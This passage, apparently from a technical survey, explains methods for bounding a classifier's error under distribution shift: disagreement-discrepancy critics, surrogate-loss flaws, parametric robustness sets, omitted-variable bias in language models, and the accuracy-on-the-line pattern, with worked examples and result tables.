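If $g$ is the true labelling $y^*$, these disagreements are errors, so $e_Q(h)=e_P(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$ exactly. The developer can't compute $\Delta(h,y^*)$ without labels, but can look for another labelling whose discrepancy is at least as large:

1. Freeze the trained network and put a new linear layer, the critic, on top of its last internal features or its output scores.
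2. Train the critic to give the same answers as the network on training inputs and different answers on unlabelled deployment inputs.
3. Repeat with several starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add that discrepancy to the network's error on held-out training data, plus a margin for sampling error.

For example, suppose a network has an error of 5%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of training inputs and 30% of deployment inputs. The discrepancy is 0.28 and the bound is 33%, before the margin. With $n_P$ and $n_Q$ held-out cases, the margin is

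$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Pn_Q}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. For 10,000 cases of each kind and $\delta=1\%$, it comes to 3.4 percentage points. Some of the deployment sets in the experiments had as few as 68 cases, which makes the margin at least 18 points.

The theorem assumes without proof that the true labelling has no larger discrepancy than the trained critic ($\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,g)$). Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that the bound holds. Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the true labels to defeat the network, and by citing earlier experiments in which linear functions of a network's features were accurate even under large shifts. The assumption fails in the example with bins and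 reversed answers. The best threshold critic there has a discrepancy of 0.02, so the method would give a bound of 2% for a model that is always wrong.

Rosenfeld and Garg also predicted that the condition would fail in practice under domain-adversarial training, which teaches a network features that look the same on both data sets. A classifier that guesses "deployment" whenever the critic and the network disagree has accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$ on an equal mix of the two sets, where $\Delta$ is the critic's discrepancy. So if no classifier can tell the features apart, no critic can have a large discrepancy, even though the network's true error may still be high.

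They tested the method on 11 image data sets, including satellite photographs from later years, tissue samples from other hospitals, corrupted images, and photographs of animals and objects whose subtypes differed between training and testing. They used five training methods, of which two were domain-adversarial and three were not ("ordinary" below). The gap is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual error, in percentage points.

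| Method | Held, ordinary training | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on internal features | 100% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Critic on output scores | 98.9% | 15 | 75% | 9 |
| Critic on output scores, no margin | 76% | 8 | 42% | 6 |
| Thresholded confidence (ATC), an earlier estimate | 30% | 7 | 18% | 8 |

ATC had the smallest average gap under ordinary training, but it isn't designed as an upper bound, and it underestimated the error in 70% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg found that earlier estimates of this kind became more optimistic as the true error grew. Their bound stayed below 100% even for accuracy drops of up to 70%. They also rescaled or shifted the earlier estimates to make them more cautious, using all data sets but one to choose the adjustment. On the remaining data set, the adjusted estimates fell somewhat short of the intended reliability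 and had larger gaps than the critic method.

### A flaw in the critic's training

Two classifiers either agree or disagree on each input, so gradient descent can't maximize disagreement directly, and Rosenfeld and Garg trained the critic with a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, optimizing this substitute can produce the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic.

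To maximize the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the network on every input that is more probable in deployment than in training. With $K$ classes, the critic that minimizes the smooth loss disagrees only on inputs that are more than $(2K-2)/K$ times as probable in deployment as in training. This factor is 1 for two classes, as it should be, but 1.33 for three, 1.8 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred. With three or more classes, the critic therefore agrees with the network on inputs that are only moderately more probable in deployment, and the error bound comes out too low.

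Their replacement loss is $-\ln(1-p)$ on deployment inputs, where $p$ is the probability that the critic assigns to the network's answer. Marchant and colleagues state that this loss is consistent for any number of classes, meaning that minimizing it always maximizes the discrepancy, but direct calculation suggests that it doesn't always. For an input 1.5 times as probable in deployment, the loss is lowest at $p=0.4$, however the critic distributes the other 0.6. The critic disagrees with the network if one rival class receives all of the 0.6, but if nine rivals share it equally, each gets 0.067 and the critic still chooses the network's answer. The proof assumes that the most probable class has a probability above one half, which need not be true with three or more classes. The new loss therefore allows the right critic where the old one excluded it, but doesn't guarantee it.

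The experimental improvement doesn't depend on the theorem. Marchant and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Under domain-adversarial training, the number of violated bounds fell from 13 to 6. But for small $\delta$, bounds from either loss failed more often than $\delta$ allows. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess among networks without domain-adversarial training.

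A larger discrepancy also makes the bound looser. The table gives some results from a separate experiment by Marchant and colleagues, who trained new networks without domain-adversarial training.

| Training data and shift | Actual error | Bound, old loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixelated images | 32.0% | 47.9% | 76.9% |
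| CIFAR-100, changed contrast | 33.0% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Satellite images, later years | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| Entity13 (13 broad classes), new subtypes | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Living17 (17 animal classes), new subtypes | 69.5% | 84.9% | 77.1% |
| Product photographs, clip art | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |

The new loss gave a bound of 100% for 7 of the 17 shifts in this experiment, while the old loss did so for 3. On Entity13, the new loss gave a bound below the actual error. Marchant and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from single rows, because they computed each bound only once and the procedure involves several random choices.

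The critic's discrepancy is also a lower limit on half the Ben-David divergence, apart from sampling error. This is because adding a linear layer on top of a network's output scores gives another network of the same architecture, so the critic belongs to the same model class. The limit was 0.97 for the contrast shift, 0.96 for clip art and 0.51 for the later satellite images. For the contrast shift, the Ben-David bound therefore exceeds 100% if the training error and $\lambda$ add up to more than 3%.

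Marchant and colleagues then altered some deployment images to raise the network's error without raising the bound. No pixel changed by more than 4 of its 255 brightness steps. With half of the Entity13 images altered, the actual error was 70%, but the new bound was 47%. The critic condition may therefore be reasonable for the shifts in standard benchmarks and still fail against an attacker.

The same critics can help detect harmful shift, the problem that CALD addresses. On a heart-disease data set with five levels of severity, a detector using the new loss had an AUC of 0.91 with ten unlabelled patients, compared with 0.82 for one using an earlier loss. With 50 patients, both detectors were nearly perfect.

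### Shifts with named parameters

A developer may have no deployment data but know what could change. For example, a model might predict disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, because doctors order tests more often for sick patients. A new testing policy could then mislead the model. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes such a change with a vector of a few parameters, $\delta$. One parameter might raise the log-odds of a test for healthy patients, and another might raise them for sick patients.

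They approximate the expected loss after the shift by a second-order Taylor expansion:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The vector $g$ and the matrix $H$ are covariances that the developer can estimate from training data. For example, let $\delta$ be a shift in patients' average age, measured in standard deviations, and suppose that age $A$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then

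$$g=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\ell,A)}{s},\qquad H=\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell,(A-m)^2\big)}{s^2}.$$

If the model does worse on older patients, $g$ is positive and an older population raises the average loss. If it does worse on both the very young and the very old, $H$ is positive.

The worst shift of size at most $R$ is the $\delta$ within that limit that maximizes the quadratic. Finding it is a standard optimization problem that can be solved quickly, even when the quadratic is not concave. For small $R$, the worst-case loss rises linearly, by about $R\lVert g\rVert$. If $g$ is zero, it rises quadratically or not at all.

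Naming the parameter can lower the worst case considerably. The age shift has a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\delta^2$, so its first-order effect on the loss is

$$\mathrm{corr}(\ell,A)\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss. Lam's worst case over every shift of the same KL has the same form without the correlation. If age and loss have a correlation of 0.2, the age shift does a fifth as much damage as the worst unrestricted shift, as long as both are small.

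#### The experiment with faces

To control the distribution of their images, Thams and colleagues used a generative model that produces faces with chosen attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick. They trained a network to predict gender from the images, then varied 31 parameters controlling how common each attribute is in various groups. They limited the size of the shift, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, to 2.

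For comparison, they also searched for the worst shift by reweighting the available cases (importance sampling). The table gives averages over 100 validation sets.

| Search method | Accuracy before shift | Predicted accuracy after shift | Actual accuracy after shift | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order expansion | 91.2% | 86.3% | 87.4% | 0.01 s |
| Importance sampling | 91.2% | 82.1% | 88.9% | 2.14 s |

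The expansion found a more harmful shift than importance sampling did in 96 of 100 trials, and its prediction was much closer to the actual accuracy. Importance sampling tends to select shifts that look harmful because a few cases receive very large weights. In a typical trial, the expansion's shift raised the rate of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered it among young men from 37.8% to 21.4%. This shift reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

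Raising the size limit fourfold, from 2 to 8, increased the average drop in accuracy about sixfold, from 3.8 to 23 points. This is faster than linear growth, but two sizes are too few to establish the shape of the relationship.

#### Where the expansion fails

The expansion is an approximation, not an upper bound. If the inputs to the earlier parabola $y=x^2$ instead come from a standard normal distribution, the least-squares line predicts 1 everywhere. When the mean of the inputs moves by $\delta$, the mean squared error is $2+4\delta^2+\delta^4$, and the expansion leaves out the $\delta^4$ term.

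| Shift in the mean | Actual squared error | Second-order expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 34 | 18 |
| 3 | 119 | 38 |

The expansion can also overestimate the loss, because an error rate can't exceed 1 but a rising quadratic has no upper limit. Thams and colleagues bound the approximation error by $\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ times the largest change in the relevant covariance along the way to the shifted distribution. The bound is zero if the model's error is the same at every input, and large if its error at one input is a poor guide to its error at nearby inputs.

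A larger practical limitation is that the changing attributes must appear in the data. The method can vary how many people in the photographs are bald but not how baldness looks. If the developer leaves out the change that actually occurs, the reported worst-case loss can be far too low.

### Shifts in unobserved variables

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) addresses changes that the developer cannot observe. It assumes that the developer has labelled texts from training and unlabelled texts from deployment. A standard estimate of the deployment loss combines reweighted training losses with a model that predicts the loss from features of the text. This estimate can adjust only for differences that appear in those features. The features may miss the writer's intention, because the text may not reveal it, or the logic of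 a mathematics problem, because a numerical summary of the words may not capture it.

Let $w$ be the density ratio and $g$ the expected loss, both computed with every relevant variable. Let $w_s$ and $g_s$ be the versions computed from the observed features alone. The estimate then misses the true deployment loss by $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-w_s)(g-g_s)]$. The omitted variables therefore cause bias only if they affect both how common a text is in deployment and how high its loss is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

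$$\text{deployment loss}\le\text{estimate}+\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The developer can estimate two of these quantities from data:

- $\sigma$ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the observed features.
- $\nu$ is the root mean square of the density ratio $w_s$.

The other three depend on the omitted variables. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variation in loss that those variables would explain. $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase $\nu^2$, and $\rho$ is the size of the correlation between the two differences in the bias formula.

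This is the chi-squared bound for reweighted cases, applied only to the hidden part of the shift. Because the average squared density ratio is $1+\chi^2$, $C_D\nu$ equals $\sqrt{\chi^2_{\text{all}}-\chi^2_{\text{observed}}}$. The bound is about 30% when the estimated error is 20%, $\sigma = 0.4$, $\nu = 1.2$ and $\rho C_YC_D = 0.2$. The bound rises linearly with $\rho C_YC_D$.

The bound also assumes that the density ratio is finite, which rules out new kinds of text, and that the expected loss given all variables, observed or not, doesn't change under the shift. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho C_YC_D$ by hiding some known features and measuring the bias this causes. This works only if the unobserved variables are about as influential as the features that were hidden.

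#### Language-model experiments

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems it had probably seen in training, and on two altered versions of it. The simple version mainly changes surface details such as the numbers, while the hard version changes the reasoning a problem requires. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both altered versions, and more so for the hard one.

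They then raised $\rho C_YC_D$ until the bound matched the measured performance. The required value was much larger for the hard version, whichever language model or word list supplied the features. It was smallest with GPT-4.1's own features, apparently because they captured the difference between the original and hard problems. Most of the other models had $\nu^2$ close to 1, meaning that they detected almost no shift. One word list gave a large negative estimate of $\nu^2$. An average of squares cannot be negative, so the estimate had failed.

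This experiment measures the strength of the omitted variables but doesn't test the bound as a forecast. Lin and colleagues used the deployment labels to choose the product, so the match was guaranteed. To test the bound, they would have to fix the product before looking at those labels.

They also trained small models to minimize the bound itself. In tests on product reviews, they hid known features and could compute the true product. There, the advantage over the standard adjustment grew with the strength of the hidden features. On two data sets with truly unknown variables, performance improved as the assumed product rose, peaked near 0.8 for ratings of emotion in sentences and near 0.06 for hate speech, and then declined. A value suited to the first task would therefore be far too pessimistic for the second.

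### Accuracy on the line

The bounds so far allow a wide range of deployment errors for any given training error, but benchmark results often follow a much more regular pattern. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues evaluated many image classifiers on new test sets built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell, but each classifier's accuracy on the new test set was an almost perfectly linear function of its accuracy on the original.

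Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to more than 3,000 models and many other shifts. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 1, so they plot it on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the corresponding point of a normal distribution. The relation is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on }Q)=a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on }P),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ for each pair of data sets. The $R^2$ values below give the share of the variation between models that the line explains.

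| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images, same procedure | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | New images, same procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

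On CIFAR-10, neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line. Training a model longer, adding data or changing its settings moved it along the line but not off it. If $a=-0.5$ and $b=1$, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on P has 78% on Q, and a model with 99% has 97%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on this pattern to predict accuracy under shift from how often pairs of models agree, without labels from Q.

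Accuracy on P does not always predict accuracy on Q. Miller and colleagues found that, for tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on P ranged from about 50% to 95% on Q. The correlation was also much weaker for some artificial corruptions, especially Gaussian noise. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation can even become negative, so that a model with better accuracy on P does worse on Q, when the training data are noisy and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the correct answer (nuisance features). The paper also proves a lower bound on the deployment error of a linear classifier under such conditions.

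Even a perfect line would not show how loss grows with shift, because each point is a different model tested under the same shift, and the horizontal axis measures accuracy on P rather than distance from it. A worst-case loss curve instead shows how the loss of one fixed model changes as the shift varies.

Straight lines are compatible with very different growth curves. Suppose each model's score for the correct class, minus its score for the other class, is normal with standard deviation 1 and mean $m$, where $m$ differs between models. A model is right when this margin is positive, so its accuracy on P is $\Phi(m)$. One kind of shift lowers every margin by $s$, which gives a perfect line with $a=-s$ and $b=1$. Another adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$, which gives a perfect line with $a=0$ and $b=1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. For a model with $m=2$:

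| Shift size $s$ | Accuracy, lower margins | Accuracy, added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 73.6% |
| Very large | approaches 0% | approaches 50% |

A study of many models would find $R^2=1$ at every $s$ for both kinds of shift. To tell the two curves apart, it would have to test the same model at several values of $s$.
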